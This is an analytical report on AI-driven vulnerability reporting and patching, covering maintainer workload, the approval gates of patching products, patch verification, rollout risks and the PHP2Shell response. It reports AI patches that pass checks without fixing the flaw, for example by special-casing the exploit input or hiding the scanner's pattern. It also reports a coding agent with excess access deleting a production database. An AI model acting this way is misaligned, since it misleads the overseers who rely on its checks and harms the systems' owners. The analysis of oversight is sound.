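| | Maintainer time lost on 100 unchecked reports | Time to check 100 reports first |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% wrong (Anthropic's outside firms) | about 4 hours | about 26 hours |
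| 56% wrong (curl's first 34 reports) | about 42 hours | about 26 hours |

By the firms' figure, dropping the check saves about 22 hours per 100 reports. The check also delays true reports, which gives attackers more time to find the flaws. In November, Anthropic had more than 31,000 candidate vulnerabilities that no outside firm had reviewed. If even half are real, the delay affects a great many users.

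But the calculation treats everyone's time as equally valuable. The checker is usually a paid employee of the finder or its contractor, while the maintainer may be a volunteer who could otherwise be fixing something. If an hour of a maintainer's time is worth six times as much as a checker's, the check breaks even at a 5.8% error rate. A factor of six doesn't seem absurd for a project whose code only two or three people understand, since the finder can hire more checkers but nobody can quickly hire more people who know the code that well.

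The 5.8% may also be too low for the reports that nobody has checked, because the outside firms look at critical and high-severity findings first and the rest may contain more mistakes. Checking also saves the maintainer time on true reports, since a good checker reproduces the flaw, explains it clearly and judges how serious it is.

Finders should therefore keep checking reports by hand for maintainers who haven't agreed to go without it, and drop the check one project and one kind of flaw at a time. A memory error with an input that reliably crashes the program is a good place to start, because the maintainer can rerun the proof in minutes. A suspected gap in access control is a worse place to start, because confirming it requires knowing who should have access. A finder could also publish the share of its reports that each project rejected, and go back to checking by hand when that share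 passes a limit.

Security Lab's researchers have to deal with their agent's wrong reports themselves, so they have good reason to improve it before sending more. When reports go out unchecked, that work falls to the maintainer, and the finder learns about a mistake only if the maintainer takes the time to reply. The finder then has less reason to notice that its agent is getting worse. HackerOne's rule on automated tools and GitHub's limits on submissions shift some of this work back to the sender.

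### When true reports outnumber the people who can fix them

Even if every report were accurate, maintainers would still have to fix the flaws. Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's count of reports rose by 3,491, or about 149 a week, while its count of patches rose by 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that were still unpatched in November, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the reports are wrong, some patches go uncounted and repairs always lag behind reports. It still suggests that checking reports faster would mostly add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

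SRLabs, a security research company, argues that the number of findings doesn't measure outcomes, because the risk remains until users install a fix. By this standard, the pilot's most important figure is the 14 fixes released, though it doesn't show how many users have installed them.

Finders have three ways to respond to a queue like this. They can send fewer reports, as some maintainers asked Anthropic to do, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. They can pay for help, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others did in March 2026 with $12.5 million in grants for sorting reports and fixing flaws. The Atlantic Council calls this a genuine start. Or they can do more of the repair themselves, as in the pilot.

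Sending fewer reports saves maintainers time but leaves confirmed flaws unreported. Anthropic says it is holding many back because of limited capacity. Its dashboard shows 4,147 more confirmed findings than checked reports, though some of those are duplicates. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws, so the finder should at least report the most severe ones first.

The 90-day deadline was meant to stop maintainers from ignoring a report, and it makes less sense for a maintainer who is working through a hundred of them. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, so the deadline for all of them had passed by August 20. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, more than 900 would still have been unpatched in November, minus any that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates. Publishing them all would give attackers hundreds of unfixed flaws at once, but waiting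 indefinitely would leave users unaware of the danger.

Garrity's breakdown of the ledger has no category for flaws that Anthropic published without a fix, so Anthropic may have mostly chosen to wait for fixes. A better rule for large batches would count the disclosure deadline from when the maintainer takes up a report, with a maximum total wait for the most serious flaws.

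## Merging and deploying patches written by AI

Even a good fix that arrives with the vulnerability report still has to be merged and then installed. As of November 2026, the main AI patching products write and test fixes without human help but stop before merging them. When fixes are merged without a reviewer, it is usually because the customer has set it up that way. Most of the software that installs updates unattended is older and contains no AI agent.

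### How far each product goes alone

Since 2024, GitHub's tools have done more of the work of fixing vulnerabilities, but they have not taken over merging the fixes. In August 2024, GitHub made Copilot Autofix generally available (GitHub, 2024). It suggested code changes in response to alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning engine. GitHub reported that developers in the beta fixed vulnerabilities three times faster when they had a suggestion. A month later, GitHub extended the feature to all public projects and told developers in *Now available for free on all public repositories* (2024) that accepting a fix was up to them.

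Agentic Autofix entered public preview in July 2026 and general release in October. A user assigns an alert to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), the agent explores the related files, writes a fix, reruns the scan and revises its work if needed, typically in two to four minutes. It then opens a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. Customers can also assign alerts through GitHub's API, so a script can start the agent with nobody present.

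A fast patching agent can fill a review queue overnight. Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, says in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026) that customers set the pace and can group fixes. Grouping shortens the queue, but a reviewer is more likely to miss one bad fix among 20, and undoing it later means separating it from the other 19. Oliveira says GitHub is responsible for the quality of its suggestions, while customers decide what to merge.

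Patches from Google's CodeMender initially needed approval from two groups of people. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced in *Introducing CodeMender* that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some of them to projects of 4.5 million lines. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and each project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches either group rejected, so we can't tell from the 72 fixes how often the agent was right.

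On July 21, 2026, Google opened CodeMender to customers in preview. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, say that developers review and approve each patch before committing it. The customer's developers have therefore replaced Google's researchers as the first reviewers. They probably know the code better but may know less about security.

Google Cloud promises in *Protect codebases at machine speed* that its CodeMender agent doesn't apply patches to the customer's version control system, where a project keeps its official code, or push code to production. The promise doesn't cover what customers build around the agent. By default, CodeMender asks before writing each file to the developer's workspace. Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* documents a flag that approves all these writes at once, a setting that permanently turns off the prompts, and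 another flag that removes the sandbox, the isolated space where the agent tests its patches.

CodeMender can also run unattended in an automated build pipeline. A customer could presumably write a short script that runs it with the questions off, commits the result and merges it. Customers of Google's triage agent similarly get automatic closure by adding a step after the agent's verdict. Google's most recent changes are more cautious. In November, it added human checks for local writes and commands and the option of an isolated virtual machine for testing exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats and fix vulnerabilities* (2026). CodeMender was still in preview.

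In GitLab 19.6, released in November 2026, a security manager can apply one of three presets (Conservative, Standard or Proactive) to many projects at once. The preset determines which severity levels the AI agents handle and whether they run automatically or on demand, according to GitLab's *Cut your vulnerability backlog with agentic remediation* (2026). For a confirmed flaw, an agent writes a fix, opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) and reruns the tests and scans. If anything fails, it reads the logs and tries again.

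All three presets, even "Proactive", leave merging subject to the project's normal approval rules, which GitLab says neither developers nor agents can bypass. In an October post, GitLab (2026) explains that administrators set the controls centrally and the author of a change can't waive them. This is a stronger design than instructing the agent to wait, but it is only as strong as the rules, and a project that requires no approvals gets no protection from it.

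The AI companies' own security agents similarly propose fixes for people to review. When Anthropic previewed Claude Code Security in February 2026, it said that developers would have to approve every fix. OpenAI's agent, which appeared as Aardvark in October 2025 and later became Codex Security, attaches a proposed patch to a finding for a person to review. Among smaller products, Pixee's *CI/CD Integration* describes fixes arriving as pull requests, subject to the customer's existing review rules for human work.

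| Product | What it does alone | Where it stops | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender (preview, July 2026) | Proves a flaw, writes a patch, tests it | Before each file write by default, and before the commit | Prompts and sandbox |
| GitHub Agentic Autofix (general release, October 2026) | Writes a fix, re-scans, revises | Draft pull request | Which alerts to assign, by hand or by script |
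| GitLab 19.6 (November 2026) | Writes a fix, runs tests and scans, revises | The project's approval rules | When agents start, and for which severities |
| Pixee | Writes a fix | Pull request | The project's review rules |

Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, a notice for a sponsored webinar, describes a new sales pitch from some vendors, in which the AI both finds the flaw and ships the fix. The speakers argue that a security engineer should approve every patch instead. They work on Xint, a product from Theori, whose RoboDuck had to patch without any human contact in DARPA's final. Theori has a commercial reason to criticize rivals, but it also knows first-hand how often such patches can go wrong.

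Google also distinguishes between what its model can do and what it lets the model do. It says Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September 2026, can find, validate and patch critical flaws without human help. But Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google is still putting more than 800,000 lines of code that its agents rewrote for an operating-system kernel through audits, testing and review before production.

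### What CodeMender checks, and what each check can miss

Suppose CodeMender is working on the 256-byte flaw from the first section. It first tries to prove the flaw is real by building an exploit, in this case the file with a stated length of 10,000, and running it in the customer's sandbox.

According to Google Cloud, CodeMender leaves a finding open if time runs out. Three of the DARPA finalists similarly withheld judgment on warnings they couldn't prove. Customers can have CodeMender mark high-confidence findings as verified without rerunning the finished exploit, which removes a check that the exploit didn't work by chance.

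The agent can use program analysis to find the cause of a crash, which the crash report may not show. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the report showed a program writing past a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked XML elements, the nested parts of a document. Static analysis covers paths that no test reaches, but it only approximates what the program will do. Dynamic analysis records exactly what happens when the program runs, but only for the inputs it receives.

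The research version also uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For the 256-byte flaw, the solver could look for a length that passes the new check and still overflows the space:

length ≤ 256 and bytes copied > 256

If no such length exists, the check works for every file, which no number of tests could establish. But the proof covers only what the formula describes. Suppose the program stores the length as a number that can be negative, and the copying function reads the same bits as a positive number. A length of −1 then passes the check, and the function tries to copy an enormous amount of data. If the formula assumes that the two numbers are always equal, the solver will not find this bug.

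Popa and Flynn also list fuzzing and differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It is unclear how many of these checks the customer version runs on each patch. Google Cloud's account of the fix command lists four steps: generate a patch, apply it to a copy of the code, build and test that copy, and rerun the exploit. The list doesn't include a solver check, so a solver may not have examined every fix.

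The build and test step runs a command that the customer configures. It catches a patch that doesn't compile or that breaks something the tests cover. In a project with few tests, it catches little beyond compile errors, and if the command only builds the program, no tests run.

Rerunning the exploit shows only that one particular attack no longer works. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists ways a patch can pass without repairing anything: skipping the code that crashes, disabling the feature, or recognizing the test input and treating it specially. The paper calls a fix that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature strictly worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance. This judgment is probably too strong when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the patch does disable the vulnerable feature. Losing the feature for a day may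 be the better choice, as long as the maintainer knows about it.

After these steps, a language model acting as a judge compares the original code with the patched version and looks for changes in behaviour that the fix didn't require. The judge can catch a problem that no test covers, such as a function that now returns nothing for ordinary files. It can also accept a plausible mistake, especially if it tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch. Google claims this step ensures that existing functions remain intact, which is too confident because it doesn't publish the check's error rate alongside the claim.

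*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives another example of a wrong patch that passed every automatic check, like those in the experiment on DARPA's flaws. In OpenSC, a smart-card library, one function turned a name from a file into a number, then used it as a position in a list without checking the list's length. The developers added the missing check. An incorrect patch instead rejected every name that the program had read successfully, which made the function useless. The patch still built, passed the project's tests and stopped the exploit, because the program never reached the dangerous line.

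Sarker and Lahiri propose using the old program as the standard for everything except the attack. Let V be the vulnerable program and P the patched one. A patch needs attention if there is an input x that V handles without crashing and for which

Obs(V, x) ≠ Obs(P, x)

where Obs is the program's observable behaviour. In OpenSC, any valid name is such an input, since the old program creates a file and the badly patched one doesn't. One such input settles that the behaviour has changed. Failing to find one settles much less, because nobody can try every input.

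The test covered 251 patches that changed the program's behaviour and 134 written by the projects' developers, all for flaws from CyberGym, the benchmark Anthropic cited for its scanner. The usual checks caught 6% of the behaviour-changing patches, while comparing the programs caught 64%. A variant that relied on a language model to propose inputs that might expose a difference caught 79%, though such a model can also report differences that don't exist.

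The method also flags some correct patches, because developers sometimes change behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC fix, the developers made the program return an error where the old version had carried on. Software can detect such a change, but someone who knows the project has to judge whether it was intended. The method works well with an approval gate, because the reviewer gets a specific file that used to work and no longer does, which is much easier to judge than an unfamiliar patch. It would help less with access-control flaws, where the old program shows data to the wrong person without crashing, so a correct patch has to change that behaviour.

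GitHub's re-scan confirms only that the scanner no longer reports the flaw, which could also happen if the new code merely hides the pattern the scanner looks for. In July 2026 GitHub announced that Agentic Autofix reran the original analysis for all alerts, including those from other companies' scanners. But GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, as it stood during the preview, warned that the agent used only CodeQL's standard set of queries, so it couldn't confirm fixes for alerts from customers' own queries or from the extended security set. GitHub also didn't guarantee the quality of fixes for third-party alerts. By November, Oliveira said the agent also reran the project's tests.

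### How AI-written fixes fare in real projects

Measured success rates vary with the model, the task and the definition of a correct patch. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 79 of about 320 model-written security patches (24.8%) were fully correct, and another 10.3% worked but left the program insecure. If those two groups are the patches that would pass a project's ordinary tests, almost 30% of the passing patches would still be vulnerable. An exploit test would catch those vulnerable patches. Because the study counts a patch as secure if it defeats an exploit, some of its 79 successes may contain the kind of mistake that Sarker and Lahiri looked for.

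*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examines 675 security-related pull requests that coding agents submitted to real projects, drawn from more than 33,000 in a collection last updated in August 2025. Maintainers had merged 354 (52.4%), closed 219 without merging, and left 102 open. A rejection didn't necessarily mean the fix was wrong, since inactivity and missing tests were common reasons.

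The researchers then scanned each project with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the pull request introduced at least one new warning. More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can sometimes use to slow a service down. A warning isn't a confirmed flaw, and we can't tell from the 15.4% whether people do any better. Still, the result is a good reason to scan for all kinds of flaw afterwards, not only the one in the alert.

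Human review at the merge is often hard to find in the record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests received a recorded review. Of those, agents alone had reviewed 57.6%, people and agents together 34.3%, and people alone 8.1%. So only about 30% of all the agent-written pull requests had any visible human review:

0.711 × (0.343 + 0.081) = 0.30

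*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no visible feedback or reviewer edits in 288 of them (79.1%). People had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

Neither study looks specifically at security fixes. Maintainers can also read a change carefully without leaving a comment, and Codex users may have checked their changes before opening the pull request. Even so, requiring a person to press the merge button is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the patch, as it was with Elastic's "AI Correct" button for alerts.

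Coding agents already help fix serious security flaws. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the code changes linked to GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which are public notices of known flaws. After removing 29 false matches, where a person shared a tool's name, they found traces of coding agents in 469 advisories, including 200 of high severity and 49 critical. In 21 of the 469, the only trace was an instruction or settings file in the project, which shows that the project used an agent but not that the agent wrote the fix.

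GitHub had published 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 by late September, so the detected share would be under 5% even if all 469 were from that year. The real share is probably higher, because the method relies on developers leaving the agent's name in the record. Segal and colleagues didn't assess whether the fixes were correct.

None of these studies measures how often maintainers later reverse an AI-written security fix. The nearest evidence concerns agent-written code in general. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers change agent-written code less often than human code, but that the changes they do make are more often corrections. A low rate of later changes could mean that the code is good or that nobody has looked at it since. A vendor that wants customers to drop human approval before merging would make a more persuasive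 case by publishing a reversal rate for its security fixes than by publishing a count of patches.

### When a change can merge without a reviewer

Small updates to third-party libraries are the clearest case of automatic merging, and the practice is older than AI agents. GitHub's Dependabot, a rule-based tool, opens a pull request when a library that a project uses has a known flaw and a fixed version exists. The project decides whether GitHub may merge that request unattended once the required checks pass.

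Version numbers help to set the limit. By a common convention, going from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 brings only repairs, going to 4.3.0 adds features, and going to 5.0.0 may break programs that rely on the old behaviour. A project might reasonably merge an update unattended if

- it is a repair release and changes no other code;
- the project's tests pass, and they exercise the library;
- the release has been public for several days, which gives others time to notice if an attacker has tampered with it;
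- the maintainers can return to the old version quickly.

The waiting period conflicts with urgency when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so a project needs a separate rule for those cases.

Help Net Security's *Legit Security extends automated fixes to vulnerable open-source dependencies* describes an agent that looks for the smallest upgrade that removes the flaw, applies it wherever the old version appears, scans again and opens a pull request. If only a major new version has the fix, the agent also proposes changes to the customer's own code. Legit Security says that its software verifies the upgrade by re-scanning, but that only an AI assessment supports the code changes, and that this difference is labeled in the pull request. A customer could therefore merge verified small upgrades automatically and send anything with new code to a developer for approval.

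Unattended merging of small library updates is a weaker precedent for AI patches than it seems, because the library's maintainers have normally reviewed the code already. A patch that an agent writes for a company's own program has had no such review, so dropping the merge approval removes the only human check. Library releases may also be losing human review, if maintainers merge agents' changes with as little scrutiny as the review studies suggest. A fix could then pass from one agent to thousands of projects without anyone reading it carefully, even though each project followed a sensible rule.

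GitLab says it gives its agents more autonomy only as the controls at each stage prove effective, which implies that it expects the limits on what they may do without approval to change. A team could reasonably start by merging without human approval only those patches that fix flaws with a reliable exploit, in an internal program with good tests, when a comparison with the old version finds no other change in behaviour. It could then publish how many of those merges it had to reverse.

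### From merged code to running systems

Writing patches faster shortens only part of the time that systems stay exposed. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted by GitLab, the median time to fully repair a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 43 days, up from 32 in 2025. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub took an average of 22 days after publication to review advisories with traces of agents and about 19 days to review others from the same months, though the difference may be due to chance. Dependabot sends alerts only after that review.

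Organizations mostly limit the danger of a bad update by staged rollout, which means installing it on a small group of machines first and on larger groups later. Whether this works depends on how common the fault is. If it affects a share p of machines, the chance that a test group of n machines meets it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the group resembles the rest.

| Test group | Fault hits 1 machine in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
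|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 machines | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 machines | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

A staged rollout also depends on someone or something noticing the fault. A crash is obvious, but a patch that quietly rejects valid files, like the bad one in OpenSC, might pass through every stage until a user complains. Each extra stage also leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer.

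Rollback returns a system to its previous version. It is often quick, but it brings back the flaw and may not restore data the new version has changed. It works only if the machine can still receive instructions.

A temporary shielding rule blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program, until the real fix arrives. For the 256-byte flaw, a filter could reject any uploaded file with a stated length over 256. The rule doesn't change the program, and an administrator can remove it in seconds. Vendors supply many of these rules ready-made, and Google announced a preview of a new set for its Cloud Armor service in November 2026. An attacker who finds another route to the flaw will get past the rule, so an organization that relies on it instead of the fix stays vulnerable.

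A shielding rule can also cause an outage. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, was adjusting its filters to protect customers from a newly published flaw in the React web framework. One change went out to its whole network within seconds, rather than in stages, and triggered an old bug. For about 25 minutes, more than a quarter of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed. An agent that is allowed to add blocking rules but not to deploy code can therefore still take a service down.

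Ordinary computers already install software updates unattended as a matter of routine. Web browsers update themselves, and Microsoft's Windows Autopatch installs Windows updates on a company's machines in successive groups, which administrators can configure and pause. These systems follow a schedule and install what the manufacturer has released, without judging whether a fix is correct.

Microsoft gave its AI agent less freedom than Autopatch. In March 2025 it announced a Vulnerability Remediation Agent for Intune, its device-management service, to rank flaws and speed up Windows patches "with admin approval". The difference is sensible because an administrator can approve Autopatch's schedule in advance, as with a SOC playbook, but can't do the same for an agent's choices.

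### One update to every machine

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which involved automation but no AI agent, shows the damage an update can do when it isn't released in stages. CrowdStrike sent a routine file of new detection data to its EDR software on Windows computers. The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's validation program had let the file through.

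The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed at every restart before they could receive the corrected file, so remote rollback failed and staff had to repair them one at a time. Releasing the file to ten machines first would almost certainly have revealed a fault this common.

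Some CrowdStrike customers thought they were protected because they could choose to run an older version of its software, but that choice didn't cover detection data, which went to everyone at once. Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing the data in stages too, and gave customers control over when and where it installs. A hospital can now update its office laptops before the machines on its wards, though the ward machines then wait longer for protection against new attacks.

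An agent that deploys patches needs the same limits, and they have to cover every way it can change a running system. A rule that covers software versions but not data files, or code but not filter settings, leaves a gap like the one CrowdStrike's customers had. The limits are easier to enforce outside the agent. For example, a release system can cap updates at 1% of machines in the first hour, whether the request comes from an engineer or a model.

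In April 2026, a general coding agent with access far beyond its task deleted a database at PocketOS, a software company. The agent wasn't a security product installing a patch, so the case provides little evidence about how reliable such products are. A merge gate wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent acted directly on a live system without proposing a change for anyone to review.

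Anthropic's training material on running coding agents in build pipelines describes permissions that would prevent much of this. The agent submits its changes as pull requests and cannot push directly to the main code. It works in a sandbox with short-lived credentials and by default has none for production. A team that wants it to deploy gives it separate tools for deploying, checking status and rolling back, each limited to a particular environment. An agent set up this way could still install a bad patch on a test server, but it would not have the credentials to delete the production database.

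## The argument that defence must act before a person can approve

The main AI patching products wait for a person's approval before merging a patch, and in more than half of the SOCs that run AI, a person still carries out every action, according to the ViB survey. Some people in the security industry think attackers have made both pauses too risky. Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash" because autonomous AI lets defenders find and repair threats at machine speed. *The AI Exploitation Era*, a marketing article from the web-hosting company Pantheon, says that attacks "have breached what human security teams can handle manually".

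Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

- Attackers now do serious damage within minutes of getting in.
- Getting a person's approval takes longer than that.
- Waiting for approval costs more than acting by mistake.
- AI agents are accurate enough to act on their own verdicts.
- Organizations should therefore stop requiring approval.

Many people accept the premises about speed but not the conclusion that defence must act before a person can approve. GitLab, for example, wants security work to run "at machine speed" with the existing reviews and approvals still in place. The claim about accuracy fails for most triage agents when real attacks are rare, though it holds for narrow detectors like those Microsoft uses for containment. People usually make the remaining claims, about time and cost, without any arithmetic.

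### Minutes to spread, weeks to repair

The usual evidence for attackers' speed is breakout time, the time between an attacker's first foothold and the first move onto another machine. The average for 2025 was 29 minutes in one security vendor's data and 34 minutes in another's.

Outsiders can't check either figure, because the vendors hold the incident records. Both companies count only the intrusions they saw, mostly among their own customers. An attack that defenders stopped on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average covers only the attackers who got further. The average also hides the spread. If a few intruders took several hours, most of the others must have been quicker than 29 minutes. Still, the two figures roughly agree, and nothing suggests that the true figure is days.

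Many versions of the speed argument cite Verizon's finding that the median time to fix known-exploited flaws rose from 32 days to 43. According to GitLab, the same Verizon report found that 31% of breaches now start with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Approval is a small part of those 43 days. A large organization has to find which of its systems contain the flaw, decide which to fix first, test the new version and install it everywhere. If approval took three days, dropping it would cut the total to 40. The median also rose while AI tools were making patches quicker to write, which suggests that writing them wasn't the main delay either.

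The 29-minute figure therefore applies to containment and the 43-day figure to deployment, so citing both as a reason to remove a single approval step confuses two problems. In deployment, faster testing and better records of what is installed would save far more time than removing human approval.

### One analyst and a queue of requests

Whether approval takes longer than 29 minutes depends mostly on how busy the approver is. Suppose one analyst needs 10 minutes on average to read a containment request, check the evidence and answer. The analyst can then handle μ = 6 requests an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour at random, the standard formula for a single-server queue gives the average time from request to answer:

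W = 1 / (μ − λ)

W is 15 minutes at 2 requests an hour and one hour at 5. Two and a half times as many requests make the wait four times as long, because an analyst who is busy 83% of the time seldom has a gap to catch up.

The chance that an answer takes longer than a time t is

P = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For t = 29 minutes, that gives about 14% at 2 requests an hour and 62% at 5. With the other vendor's 34 minutes, the shares are 10% and 57%. So approval is usually fast enough in a quiet SOC but usually too slow in a busy one. Five requests an hour isn't extreme. Vectra AI notes that 27% of organizations in the ViB survey receive 500 or more alerts a day. At 500 alerts a day, 5 requests an hour would mean that about a quarter of alerts led to a request.

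A busy SOC has several ways to shorten the wait:

| Arrangement at 5 requests an hour | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst, requests in order of arrival | 60 minutes | 62% |
| Two analysts | 12 minutes | 9% |
| One analyst, who drops other work for the one urgent request an hour | 12 minutes for urgent requests, 72 for the rest | 9% of urgent requests |
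| One analyst, with three of the five approved in advance | 15 minutes for the other two | 14% of those two, 6% of all five |

Having a manager approve some requests in advance works slightly better than adding a second analyst, because those requests never enter the queue and the analyst has more time for the others. Putting urgent requests first needs no extra resources, but it helps only if software can identify which ones are urgent.

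In some ways, the formula understates how often approval would come too late. The attacker's 29 minutes start at the break-in, before the request reaches the analyst. If an alert fires 10 minutes after the break-in and the agent spends 6 minutes on it, about what Google's triage agent needs with its default delay, the analyst has only 13 minutes left to answer. Even at 2 requests an hour, 42% of answers would then come too late.

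Requests also cluster during an attack instead of arriving at random. If 20 come in at once, the last one waits more than three hours. The table also assumes that somebody is always on shift. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes more than four full-time people, so a hospital with three analysts can't do it. A request that arrives there at midnight waits until morning. The case for letting software act alone is therefore strongest at night in small organizations.

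### Putting a price on delay and on mistakes

A late answer does harm only if the alert was real, and an unapproved action does needless harm only if it wasn't. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, w the chance that approval comes too late, H the harm if the attacker spreads, and M the harm from a mistaken action. Acting without approval is better on average when

p × w × H > (1 − p) × M

In the quiet SOC, w is 14%. If half of the agent's containment requests there concern real attacks, acting without approval is better on average when the harm from a spreading attack (H) is more than about seven times the harm from a mistaken isolation (M). That is almost certainly true for an ordinary laptop, since a mistake would lose one employee an afternoon's work, while an attack could take out the company's file servers. If only 3.6% of the requests are real, as in the earlier example of the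 triage agent, H has to be about 190 times M. If 99% are real, H only has to exceed about 7% of M.

So whether delay does more harm than mistakes depends more on precision than on anything else, and a mistake affecting a production server or a hospital ward can do enormous harm.

The inequality assumes that the analyst is always right. An analyst who approves everything prevents no mistakes and still causes the delay, so the gate does more harm than good. Vectra AI mentions a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference titled "Stop Pressing 1: Measuring Human Rubber-Stamping in Agent Oversight". A SOC could measure how often its analysts rubber-stamp requests by slipping a few harmless test cases into the queue and counting how many they approve for containment.

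### What ran by itself during PHP2Shell

In October 2026, defenders had to race attackers over two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

Deciding on a repair took the longest. According to *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet @IT, a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody had found a way to attack it, and each proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or making servers easier to crash. The security team wanted consensus among the developers, couldn't get it, and let the work stall.

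On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with AI tools, and on August 11 it reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The fix came out 71 days later, on October 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* repeats OpenAI's explanation that the fix needed major changes to the PHP engine. @IT reports that AI helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and decided on the fixes. OpenAI also says in *Patch the Planet* that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release.

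The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. It has since called the stalled repair a "structural failure" and, @IT reports, is changing its procedures so that a majority can decide and leaders get involved earlier. Faster approval would clearly have helped here, but people will still make the decision under the new procedures.

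The team had planned to publish on October 22 but brought the release forward a day after details leaked on October 20. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, as quoted in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026). Richter also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who reported thousands of attempts on the company's network in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

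No person could have approved blocking each of those requests, and nobody had to, because Cloudflare had switched on filter rules by default before the flaws became public (Cloudflare, 2026). EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) gives the time as 03:02 UTC on October 21, about 11 hours before the official release and an hour after the earliest of the attack programs that Amazon found circulating that day. The rules covered both free and paying customers, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

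| Defensive step | What people did | What happened without further approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing PHP | Judged the reports, chose and released the fix | AI tools helped to verify attacks | @IT |
| Blocking attack traffic | Prepared the protections during the embargo | The filter checked requests and responses by itself | Cloudflare; OpenAI |
| Updating managed sites | The host's staff installed the fix | Customers did nothing | *php2shell PHP Flaw* |
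| Updating self-managed servers | The owner waited for a package and installed it | Nothing, unless the owner had automatic updates | *php2shell PHP Flaw* |
| Taking sites offline | Each organization decided for itself | None reported | ITPro |

The web host hosting.com describes the managed updates in *php2shell PHP Flaw*. Its customers had in effect approved them in advance by buying a managed plan. The host could also apply the fix to the old PHP version each site was already running, so a hurried update was less likely to break anything. This mattered because nearly 73% of PHP installations ran unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware.

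In a similar emergency in July, WordPress had warned Cloudflare about two flaws before announcing them, and Cloudflare had turned on blocking rules for all customers on the day of the fix. Molteni, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that such rules are "not a substitute for patching". The hosting company InstaWP told its customers they didn't have to do anything.

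Both cases support the speed argument for one kind of action, temporary blocking with a rule that people prepared beforehand. The accounts of these cases do not describe an AI agent choosing the response. The rules were ready because Cloudflare had learned of the flaws before the public did. Fast rule changes are also risky, as Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 had shown.

The shutdowns test the claim that delay does more harm than mistakes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix at once. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that went offline. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the website that carried its guidance.

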